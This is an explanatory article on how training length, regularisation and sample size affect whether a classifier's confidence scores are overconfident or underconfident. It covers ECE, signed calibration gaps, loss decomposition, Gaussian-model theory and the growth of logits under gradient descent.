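# How underfitting and overfitting affect the calibration of a classifier's confidence scores

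## Confidence scores, calibration, underfitting and overfitting

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "dog" or sorting a support ticket into one of twelve topics. Most classifiers also give every class a probability, and the probability of the class they pick serves as a confidence score. Calibration is how closely these scores match the share of predictions that are correct. It matters when people or programs act on the scores. For example, a company might let software answer a ticket when the confidence is at least 0.9 and pass the rest to a person. If the scores are too high, the software can answer more tickets wrongly than the company expects, without anyone noticing. Khan and Misri (2026) measured this kind of overconfidence in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. On questions with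 twelve options, a small text classifier called Laya had a mean confidence of 95% and was right 72% of the time.

Training affects a model's confidence scores as well as its accuracy. A model underfits when it has not yet captured the patterns in its training data, and overfits when it fits that data at the expense of new examples. A natural guess is that underfitting makes confidence too low and overfitting makes it too high. Several of the terms have more than one meaning, so they need careful definitions before that guess can be tested.

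### From logits to a confidence score

A neural network classifier ends by computing one raw number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Confidence depends on the differences between the logits, so doubling all three, to 4, 2 and 0, raises it to 0.87. The model still predicts the first class because that class still has the largest logit.

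Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that a score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the standard definition: out of 100 predictions that each have confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, a model has perfect calibration if

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

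Calibration is a property of a model on a whole set of data, because a single prediction is either right or wrong (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) points out that a classifier that always returns a confidence of 0.5 on a task with two equally common classes is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time. Its scores are still useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. A model that has learned nothing can therefore be perfectly calibrated, so low accuracy alone does not show that a model is underconfident.

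### Measuring the error and its direction

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. The simplest summary is the signed confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a mean confidence of 55.3% and an accuracy of 76.7% for a version of Laya tuned for business workflows, a signed gap of −0.214.

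An average can hide details, so researchers also draw a reliability diagram. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal shows overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and a point above it shows underconfidence. (*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), a broader survey, reverses this rule.) The same model can be underconfident at low confidence and overconfident at high confidence. The plain diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so it is best read next to a histogram of the scores.

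The most common single number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With n predictions in M bins, and nₘ of them in bin m,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where accₘ is the accuracy in the bin and confₘ is its mean confidence. ECE is the average height of the gaps in the reliability diagram, weighted by how many predictions lie in each bin. Its value depends on the choice of bins and tends to come out too high in small samples, but the more basic limitation for the present question lies in the absolute value bars, which discard the direction of the error.

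Consider two checkpoints, that is, saved copies of a model from different moments of a training run. Each makes 100 predictions on the same test set. At the earlier checkpoint every prediction has confidence 0.60 and 70 are right. At the later one every prediction has confidence 0.95 and 85 are right. All of a checkpoint's predictions then fall into one bin, and the sum has a single term:

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Signed gap |
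|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.70 | \|0.70 − 0.60\| = 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.95 | 0.85 | \|0.85 − 0.95\| = 0.10 | +0.10 |

Between the two checkpoints, the model went from underconfident to overconfident, so they need opposite corrections. Someone who compared only their ECE would wrongly conclude that training had left calibration unchanged.

Without the absolute value bars, the ECE sum equals the signed gap, apart from the choice of sign. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this signed version and recommends it only as a companion to ordinary ECE, because bins with opposite errors can cancel. Because of this cancellation, the size of the signed gap can never exceed ECE, and the two are equal when all the bins err in the same direction. In Nandakishore's model, every occupied bin lay above the diagonal,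 so ECE equaled the size of the signed gap. It was 0.214 whether the calculation used 10, 15 or 20 bins.

Khan and Misri's results illustrate this cancelling. Their version of Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on the twelve-option questions and underconfident by 0.05 on the far more numerous questions with three to five options. ECE over all the questions together was 0.073, about half the average of 0.143 when ECE was computed separately for each question type. Neither the signed gap nor ECE is enough alone, because a signed gap near zero can hide large errors and a large ECE doesn't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. To address this, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part.

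### Underfitting and overfitting

Textbooks usually define underfitting and overfitting with two curves, one for the model's performance on its training data and one for its performance on held-out data. The held-out data is either a validation set, used for decisions during training, or a test set, used for the final measurement. Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning* describes a model as underfitting early in training, while both curves improve together. The model is overfitting later, when the training curve keeps improving while the validation curve flattens and then gets worse.

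Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* instead uses the gap between the training and validation error curves. Underfitting means that both errors are substantial and close together, while a training error far below the validation error indicates overfitting. The chapter adds that overfitting in this sense is not always bad, since the best deep learning models often do far better on their training data than on new data. The direction of the curves is a more useful criterion for questions about training length. By that criterion, a model overfits when further fitting of the training data makes some stated measure worse on new data.

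The measure has to be stated because accuracy and log loss can move in opposite directions. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class, averaged over examples. Most classifiers are trained to reduce it. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, but log loss depends on the differences between logits and rises sharply when the model makes confident mistakes.

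A model can overfit in log loss without losing accuracy. Suppose a two-class model is right on 80 of 100 test examples, and on every example the logit of the class it picks exceeds the other logit by 2. Its confidence is 88% on every example, and its average log loss is 0.53. If further training doubles all the logits and changes nothing else, the model makes the same 80 correct predictions, but its confidence rises to 98%. The loss on each correct prediction falls from 0.13 to 0.02, while the loss on each wrong one rises from 2.13 to 4.02, so the average rises to 0.82.

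Real training runs behave similarly. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its log loss on the test set rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Wenger and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer to read handwritten digits. Its ECE increased after 20 epochs (full passes through the training data), even though its test accuracy kept improving.

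Newer experiments show a similar pattern. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then climbed to 1.13, while training loss dropped to 0.16. Validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9, so overfitting showed in both measures but much more in log loss. The rise in log loss suggests worse calibration but doesn't prove it, because log loss also rises when a model gets worse at separating the classes. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports language models whose validation loss rose while their scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. A multiple-choice test only requires the right answer to have a lower loss than the wrong ones, and that gap kept widening.

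Saying that a model "has overfitted" can mean either that it makes more mistakes on new data, or that it makes the same number or fewer but gives worse probabilities. Only the second meaning directly concerns confidence.

### Four meanings of "too little training"

"Underfitting" is also ambiguous, because people speak of "too little training" in at least four situations: few update steps, few labelled examples, strong regularisation, and a model too simple for the task. Only the first is a short schedule, where the optimiser has updated the model's weights too few times and more passes over the same data would improve both curves.

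A shortage of labelled examples often has the opposite effect to a short training schedule. For a fixed model, less data makes overfitting more likely and more severe, according to *Generalization*. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images. The network reached 100% accuracy on those 12 images and 72.7% on 150 others. Its validation loss fell to 0.456 at epoch 277, then rose to 0.573 by epoch 400. In terms of log loss, the network underfitted until epoch 277 and overfitted afterwards, although the data set stayed the same. Wang lists scarce data, combined with a large network, among the causes of overconfidence. An experiment that finds overconfidence after cutting the number of examples therefore does not show the effect of a short schedule.

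Regularisation techniques limit how closely a model fits its training data. One of them, weight decay, continually pulls the weights towards zero. With heavy weight decay, a model may underfit no matter how many epochs it trains for. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy was best with a moderate amount of weight decay, but calibration kept improving well beyond that amount, even though the model was less accurate there.

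A model may also underfit because it is too simple for its task, like a straight line fitted to points on a curve, and then extra epochs cannot help. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network from the 1990s with the 110-layer network on the same photographs. The older network was less accurate, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the 110-layer network was clearly overconfident. The two networks differ in much more than size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of simplicity, but it does show that a weak model is not necessarily underconfident.

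### Temperature scaling and early stopping

Temperature scaling is a standard technique for correcting confidence scores after training. It divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the predicted class stays the same. In the two-class example above, dividing the doubled logits by about 2.9 would bring confidence from 98% back to 80%, which matches the accuracy.

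*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version of early stopping. Training ends once a chosen validation measure has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, called the "patience", and the user keeps the checkpoint with the best value. The choice of measure also matters, since validation loss and validation accuracy may reach their best values at different epochs.

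### Does each regime have its own effect on confidence?

The sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy is not enough by itself to tell underfitting from overfitting, because causes outside training can produce either sign. Both versions of Laya came with a configuration file containing temperatures that rescaled their logits. In the underconfident version that Nandakishore tested, these settings divided the logits by between 1.25 and 1.98, which lowers confidence, although the best single temperature was 0.469. Using that value instead cut ECE on held-out data from 0.204 to 0.037. On the twelve-option questions where Khan and Misri found overconfidence, the settings doubled the logits, which raises confidence. At least part of each error could therefore come from these settings, regardless of how long the model was trained.

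Better evidence would come from measuring the signed gap, ECE and accuracy on held-out data at successive checkpoints, and from varying the number of update steps while keeping the data, architecture and regularisation fixed. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) studies the closely related question of how calibration evolves during training and what governs it. In its experiments, ECE rises, peaks and then declines during training, which fits poorly with a simple rule that more training means worse calibration.

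Short training might consistently leave a classifier's confidence below its accuracy, or it might make confidence too low in some models and too high in others. Long training might raise confidence in every case, or only when the model sees the same examples many times.

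## Mathematical models that compare a classifier's confidence with its skill

Training changes both how well a classifier's scores separate the classes and how extreme those scores are. Whether the classifier ends up overconfident or underconfident depends on how these two changes compare. Simple mathematical models make this comparison exact, starting with a split of the loss into two parts.

### Splitting the loss

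The split holds for any proper loss, one whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Log loss and the Brier score (the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome) are both proper. Let ℓ(p, q) be the average loss from stating probabilities p for examples whose classes occur with frequencies q. For a proper loss, ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for every p.

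Take all the examples to which a classifier gives the same probabilities s, and let c be the actual class frequencies among them. If 70% of the images with a 90% score for "cat" are cats, and the only other class is "dog", then s = (0.9, 0.1) and c = (0.7, 0.3). The average loss in this group is

ℓ(s, c) = [ℓ(s, c) − ℓ(c, c)] + ℓ(c, c)

The part in brackets is never negative, and for log loss and the Brier score it is zero only when s = c. Its average over all groups is the calibration error. The average of the last term is the refinement error, which is small when the scores sort the examples into groups that each consist almost entirely of one class.

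*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proved that refinement error is also the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the scores. If a correction replaces every score s with g(s), the examples in a group still share one score, so their average loss becomes ℓ(g(s), c). This loss reaches its minimum, ℓ(c, c), when g(s) = c. The best correction therefore replaces each score with the group's actual class frequencies, and the remaining loss is the refinement error. Calibration error is the loss that this correction removes. Fitting a simple correction such as temperature scaling on held-out data gives an estimate of both errors, although it may miss some of the calibration error.

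In the earlier example of a two-class model with 80% accuracy, doubling the logits raised log loss from 0.53 to 0.82. If the model is equally accurate whichever class it picks, the best correction sets every confidence to 80%, which gives a loss of 0.50 with or without the doubling. This 0.50 is the refinement error, and the rest of the loss is calibration error, which rose from 0.03 to 0.32. A classifier that always returns 0.5 on two equally common classes has no calibration error but a refinement error of 0.69, the highest possible for that task.

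### One number for skill and one for confidence

Like ECE, calibration error in this sense has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. To find out when a classifier is overconfident, Berta and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve. Two classes are equally common. The features x of an example follow a normal distribution with mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and with the same covariance matrix Σ in both. The true probability of the first class is then σ(w\*ᵀx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function and w\* = 2Σ⁻¹μ. A linear classifier with weights w assigns that class the probability σ(wᵀx). Its single logit, wᵀx, corresponds to the difference between two logits.

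Two numbers describe this classifier completely:

- its confidence level, the norm ‖w‖ = √(wᵀΣw), which is the standard deviation of the logit within a class
- its skill, a = wᵀΣw\* / ‖w‖, which is the distance between the average logits of the two classes, counted in those standard deviations

Doubling the weights doubles their norm and makes every score more extreme, but it doesn't change the skill, which depends only on the direction of w. The classifier makes a mistake when the logit falls on the wrong side of zero. Zero lies a/2 standard deviations from each class average, so the error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Refinement error also depends only on a, and falls as a rises.

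Bayes' rule then shows how far to trust the scores. Among examples with logit z, the true log-odds of the first class (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) are

(a / ‖w‖) · z

The classifier's stated log-odds are z, so it is calibrated when its norm ‖w‖ equals its skill a. It is overconfident when ‖w‖ > a and underconfident when ‖w‖ < a. The factor a/‖w‖ is the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from regressing the outcomes on the stated log-odds. Its inverse, ‖w‖/a, is the temperature that corrects the scores.

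A classifier with a = 2 has an error rate of Φ(−1), or 15.9%, whatever its norm. At norm 4, a stated probability of 88% corresponds to a logit of 2, but the true log-odds are half that, so the real probability is 73%. At norm 1, the true log-odds are twice the logit, so when the classifier states 73%, the real probability is 88%.

| Norm | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Calibration slope | Correcting temperature |
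|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 84.1% | −0.106 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 91.7% | 84.1% | +0.076 | 0.5 | 2 |

In this model, a poorly trained classifier can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on how large its weights are relative to the little it has learned. With a = 0.5, the error rate is 40%, and a norm of 1, which was too low for the better classifier, is twice what it should be.

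A single temperature removes all the calibration error here because the true log-odds are proportional to the classifier's. If one class is more common than the other, or the two means are not centred on zero, the correction also needs an added constant. Real classifiers can depart further from this pattern, and temperature scaling then leaves some calibration error.

### How regularisation moves the norm and the skill

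In this model, the norm need not match the skill. Berta and colleagues next studied the norm and skill that logistic regression reaches when it learns the weights from n examples with p features each. They added an L2 penalty, the linear-model version of weight decay, so the weights minimise the average log loss on the training data plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In the limit where n and p grow together at a fixed ratio, formulas give both the norm and the skill for every λ.

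A strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so their norm is small relative to the classifier's skill and the classifier is underconfident. As the penalty weakens, the norm grows and can become too large relative to the skill, making the classifier overconfident. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a related model in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, with overconfidence when the penalty strength λ is small and underconfidence when it is large.

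The penalty also changes the direction of the weights, and therefore the skill. Under a very strong penalty, the weights point roughly along μ, which fails to give more weight to features that vary less. Under a weak penalty, they are closer on average to the ideal direction, Σ⁻¹μ, but fit more of the noise in the training sample. Skill is highest at an intermediate penalty that balances these two faults. The norm need not equal the skill at that same λ, so refinement error and calibration error generally have different minimisers. The λ that minimises total loss is a compromise between the two and usually doesn't minimise either error.

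The worked case has half as many features as examples, a best possible error rate of 10%, and feature variances spread evenly over a range. Choosing λ by refinement error and then correcting the scores gives a log loss 2% lower than choosing λ by total loss. Fits to 2,000 simulated examples, repeated 50 times, closely matched the theory. For other feature distributions, ratios of features to examples, and levels of difficulty, the modelled reduction reached 25%. The reductions were largest where the two minimising values of λ were far apart.

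The distribution of useful information across the features determines which error reaches its minimum first as the penalty weakens. A feature that varies little within each class is more informative because it separates the classes more cleanly.

- When most features are about equally informative, calibration error is almost always lowest first. Berta and colleagues link this case to computer vision, where they saw the same order in neural networks.
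- When most features are poor and a few good ones hide among them, refinement error tends to be lowest first. They suggest genomics and the analysis of tissue images as possible examples.
- When good and bad features are widely spread, either order can occur, depending on the difficulty of the task and the number of features per example.

If the norm overtakes the skill only once as the penalty weakens, a classifier that reaches its best calibration before its peak skill is overconfident at peak skill. A classifier that reaches peak skill first is still underconfident at that point, and weakening the penalty further would improve its calibration but make it worse at separating the classes.

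The usual ways of choosing λ can therefore produce different calibration with almost the same accuracy. Clarté and colleagues compared the λ that minimises the error rate with the λ that minimises log loss. Test error and test loss were nearly the same for both. In most settings, the classifier with λ chosen by log loss was much less overconfident, and with few examples per feature it was slightly underconfident. With many examples and noisier labels, it was more overconfident than the classifier with λ chosen by error rate.

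### Overconfidence without excess capacity

A classifier can be overconfident even without excess capacity. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found overconfidence in logistic regression trained without a penalty on data that a logistic model had generated, with many more examples than parameters. They were testing a common explanation of overconfidence, which is that a model with more parameters than training examples can often classify every example correctly and then keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its weights.

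Their theorem concerns n examples with d normally distributed features, where both numbers grow and the ratio d/n stays fixed at a small value. For every stated probability p between 0.5 and 1, the true probability is lower than p by about

Cₚ · d/n, with Cₚ > 0

Ten times as many examples per feature thus makes the overconfidence about ten times smaller, but does not turn it into underconfidence. This bias is specific to problems with many features. If the number of features d stays fixed while the number of examples n grows, classical statistics predicts a random error that is about equally likely to be overconfidence or underconfidence.

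Noise in the learned weights causes the overconfidence. Weights learned from a finite sample lie at some angle θ to the true weights w\*. Among examples with stated probability p, the true logit is a rescaled version of the stated logit plus random variation of size ‖w\*‖ sin θ. Above a probability of 0.5, the logistic curve flattens as the logit rises, so this variation lowers the average probability, and the classifier's scores do not account for it. For example, if half the true logits in a group are 1 and half are 3, the average probability is 84%, whereas it would be 88% if every logit were 2.

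Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples showed overconfidence at every sample size, and more in smaller samples. Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to 25,000 photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features each. The model was overconfident on the real labels and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, so the wrong choice of model could not explain the overconfidence.

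They then replaced the logistic function with other increasing S-shaped functions, called activation functions, and matched the loss to each. The classifier is overconfident at p, for small enough d/n, whenever the function bends downwards (is concave) at the logit z that yields p. It is underconfident at p if two conditions hold:

- E[Q · σ″(Q)] > 0, where Q is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖w\*‖²
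- σ″(z) > 2z · σ′(z) / ‖w\*‖²

Both require the function to bend upwards strongly enough over some positive logits, which the logistic function never does. Bai and colleagues constructed a function that does, ½ + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π, but the simulated classifier was underconfident only for probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. Underconfidence cannot cover the whole range because a function that rises towards 1 has to bend downwards eventually.

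A classifier can therefore be overconfident without excess capacity, although excess capacity can make the overconfidence extreme. If a linear model can separate the training classes perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution, and its weights grow until nearly every score is close to 0 or 1. Even when the model cannot separate the classes, its overconfidence grows with the number of parameters per example. These results assume no penalty. Bai and colleagues note that an L2 penalty generally reduces the error, and in the models that include a penalty, a strong enough one makes the classifier underconfident.

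More data may not remove the error completely if the model has the wrong form. Clarté and colleagues fitted logistic regression to labels from a probit model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. At a stated probability of 75%, the overconfidence levelled off at about 0.001 instead of shrinking to zero. That is negligible in practice, but the two curves also differ very little.

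An adjustment fitted after training can correct this kind of overconfidence. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, showed that the right adjustment depends on the angle between the learned and true weights, and that a larger angle requires scores closer to chance. Platt scaling is an adjustment that multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. They showed that if the true probabilities follow a cumulative normal curve and the held-out set is large, Platt scaling gives calibrated scores with the lowest expected loss of any adjustment to the logit.

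### From regularisation to training time

These models vary the strength of a penalty or the size of the sample, but not the number of epochs, so applying them to short or long training relies on an analogy. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss. If the weights start at zero, they are still small after a few steps, as they would be under a strong penalty, and can grow over many steps, as they could under a weak one.

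The analogy between early stopping and a penalty has been proved in a close form for least squares regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes. Least squares with a penalty of strength λ is called ridge regression. Along a direction in which the features have variance s, ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the unpenalised fit, and gradient descent stopped at time t keeps 1 − e⁻ᵗˢ. These shares are similar but not identical when t = 1/λ. For example, if s, t and λ all equal 1, ridge regression keeps 50% and gradient descent keeps 63%. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved that, with t = 1/λ, the estimation error of gradient descent with infinitely small steps is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. When both methods use their best settings and their errors are averaged over possible true coefficients,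 the ratio is at most 1.22.

Early stopping can also substitute for a ridge penalty, but a ridge penalty cannot always replace early stopping. In *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), early stopping helped only when the ridge penalty was weaker than its best value, and it then did about as well as the best penalty alone. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, showed that early-stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant factor worse than ridge regression, whereas on some problems even the best ridge penalty does far worse than early stopping.

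Least squares has no confidence scores, so these theorems do not directly concern calibration. For log loss, the proved links between early stopping and penalties are looser. In *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025), Paik, Zhou and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the penalised loss of an early-stopped model for all smooth convex losses, including that of logistic regression, though they describe their inequalities as somewhat coarse. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that if a linear classifier's weights converge to a direction either as training continues or as the penalty vanishes, they converge to the same direction in both cases. In the two-class Gaussian model, classifiers whose weights share a direction have equal skill, but their confidence can differ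 because it depends on the norm of the weights.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any smooth convex loss, the early-stopped weights have between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of the matching penalised weights, and the angle between them is at most 45°. These bounds are too wide to show whether the early-stopped classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose that all features have variance 1 and a penalised classifier has a skill of 2 and a norm of 2, so it is calibrated. The matching early-stopped classifier could have any norm from about 1.2 to 6.8, so it might be underconfident or heavily overconfident.

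The same paper also has a theorem directly about calibration and training time, for logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many features as examples. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the model's stated probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If it runs until convergence, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the log loss on new data grows without limit. Calibration error here means the average squared difference between each input's stated and true probabilities, which is stricter than requiring them to match on average among inputs with the same score. The right stopping time depends on the true weights, so the theorem doesn't give a practical way to find it.

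In the Gaussian model, stopping training too soon can leave the classifier underconfident or overconfident, depending on its initial weights. If the weights start at zero and the first small step points in a useful direction, the skill is already positive while the norm is still close to zero, so the classifier is underconfident. If the weights start at random values, the norm is positive before the classifier has any skill, so it starts out overconfident. Neural networks normally start from random weights, but their loss is not convex, so none of these theorems establishes whether they are overconfident or underconfident early in training.

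## Why longer training on the same data raises confidence

A model can keep lowering its log loss on an example it already classifies correctly by becoming more confident about it. If the model goes through the same examples often enough to get all of them right, it no longer makes any mistakes on the training data that would limit its confidence.

### The gradient of log loss

For an example whose true class is y, log loss is −log p_y. Its derivative is −(1 − p_y) with respect to the logit of the true class, and p_k with respect to the logit of any other class k. A step of gradient descent therefore pushes the true class's logit up and the others down, and the push weakens as p_y approaches 1.

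The margin m of an example is the logit of its true class minus the largest logit of any other class, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. Log loss pushes the true-class logit up with strength 1 − p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class. With two classes, this strength equals 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It never reaches zero, because finite logits never give a probability of exactly 1. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, Rony and colleagues, 2022) notes that training therefore cannot reach the minimum of log loss, and that it keeps driving the probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after the classification error is zero.

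Rounding on a real computer can stop training from raising confidence further. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, describe how rounding makes the softmax return exactly 1 when the margin is large enough. In 32-bit arithmetic with two classes, this happens at a margin of about 17. By then the confidence is within one ten-millionth of 100%, so the limit comes far too late to prevent overconfidence.

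Other losses can have a finite target. Suppose a ten-class network is trained with squared error to give the true class a logit of 1 and every other class 0. Even if it fits these targets perfectly, the softmax gives the true class a confidence of only e/(e + 9), or about 23%. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* uses this calculation to explain why its networks trained with squared error were severely underconfident.

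### Enlarging all the logits

Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers its training loss. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves this for any number of classes. The loss on one example can be written as

log(1 + Σₖ exp(zₖ − z_y)), summed over the classes k other than y

If the prediction is right, every difference zₖ − z_y is negative. Multiplying the logits by a number above 1 makes each difference more negative, so every term in the sum shrinks and the loss falls.

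Mistakes in the training data change this. With two classes, let z be the difference between the logits, and let "correct" be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. As all the logits grow by a common factor, the average loss changes at a rate proportional to

the average of |z| · (confidence − correct)

Scaling up a model's logits makes it more confident, which lowers the training loss on examples it classifies correctly and raises the loss on those it gets wrong. If the model is better than chance but still makes some mistakes on the training data, these effects balance at some scale. At that scale, its average confidence matches its training accuracy when both are weighted towards examples with large logits. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, larger logits always lower the loss, so further training pushes its confidence towards 100%. This matches its accuracy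 on the training data but is usually higher than its accuracy on new data.

Reusing the same data matters because new examples would keep including some that the model gets wrong, and each confident mistake would push the logits back down.

A neural network can enlarge its logits by enlarging its weights. In a three-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the logits by 1.1³, or about 1.33. In most other architectures, enlarging the last layer also enlarges the logits. Prieto and colleagues tested whether training scales up the weights in this way, using small networks that learned tasks such as addition modulo 113. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates lined up closely with the existing weights, and their cosine similarity reached 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 means the same direction.

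Prieto and colleagues then built an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only scales the weights. Networks trained with it reached high test accuracy without the long initial phase of overfitting typical of these tasks. The logits therefore did not need to grow for the networks to become accurate, at least on such small artificial problems.

### How fast the weights grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the speed of this growth for linear classifiers. Their main theorem concerns two classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly on the training data. With a small enough constant learning rate and no penalty, the weights after t steps are

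w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The direction of ŵ puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The logits grow logarithmically with training time because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At a large margin m, an example's gradient is about exp(−m), so the margins of the examples nearest the decision boundary grow by roughly exp(−m) per step. After t steps, these margins have grown like log t, and the training loss has fallen like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log t, and so roughly doubles the logits.

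The direction of the weights settles very slowly, and its distance from the limit shrinks like 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period when the norm of the weights grows while their direction slowly rotates. In the Gaussian model, this corresponds to confidence that keeps rising while skill changes little.

On held-out data, a single example that ŵ misclassifies is enough to make the total log loss rise in proportion to log t. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of its weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and its validation loss from 0.52 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They argued that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, since it reflects only the larger norm. That argument is reasonable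 for someone who uses only the predicted classes, but the larger norm also makes the confidence scores too high.

Longer training can also reduce accuracy. For a broad class of the noisy problems that Wu and colleagues studied, gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many. In these cases, long training can worsen both the direction and the size of the weights.

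The logarithmic law extends to more than two classes, but only partly to deep networks. It applies to the last layer if the layers below it stop changing and make the classes separable. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2020) proved that the logits of a whole network also grow logarithmically once it fits its training data, provided that scaling every weight only scales the logits, as in the ReLU network described above. Experiments show the weights growing in other architectures too. In *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025) trained three kinds of image classifier on three data sets and tracked a version of the norm suited to deep networks. Without weight decay, this norm always increased throughout training.

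### Weight decay and the learning rate

A classifier with a single weight w shows what can limit this growth. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and in the training data the sign of x always gives the class, so every training example has margin w. In new data, the sign is right only 90% of the time. With any positive w, the classifier is therefore 100% accurate on the training data and 90% accurate on new data, and its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−w)) on every example.

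If the weight starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, confidence is about 69% after 20 steps, 90% after 100 steps and 99% after 1,000. The classifier is underconfident on new data before step 100 and overconfident afterwards, although its predicted labels never change.

Weight decay pulls the weight back towards zero in proportion to its size. The pull strengthens as the weight grows, while the push from log loss fades, so the two must meet. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, they balance where

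λw = 1/(1 + exp(w))

| Penalty strength λ | Final weight | Confidence | Signed gap on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% | +0.07 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% | +0.095 |

Weight decay limits how confident the model can become, but that limit depends on the regularization strength λ and the training data, not on the model's accuracy on new examples.

Prieto and colleagues describe the same balance in their networks, where scaling up the weights eventually raises the penalty by more than it lowers the log loss. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) also finds that weight decay stops the weights from diverging. It distinguishes weight decay from a penalty on the logits, which gives each example's logits a finite target.

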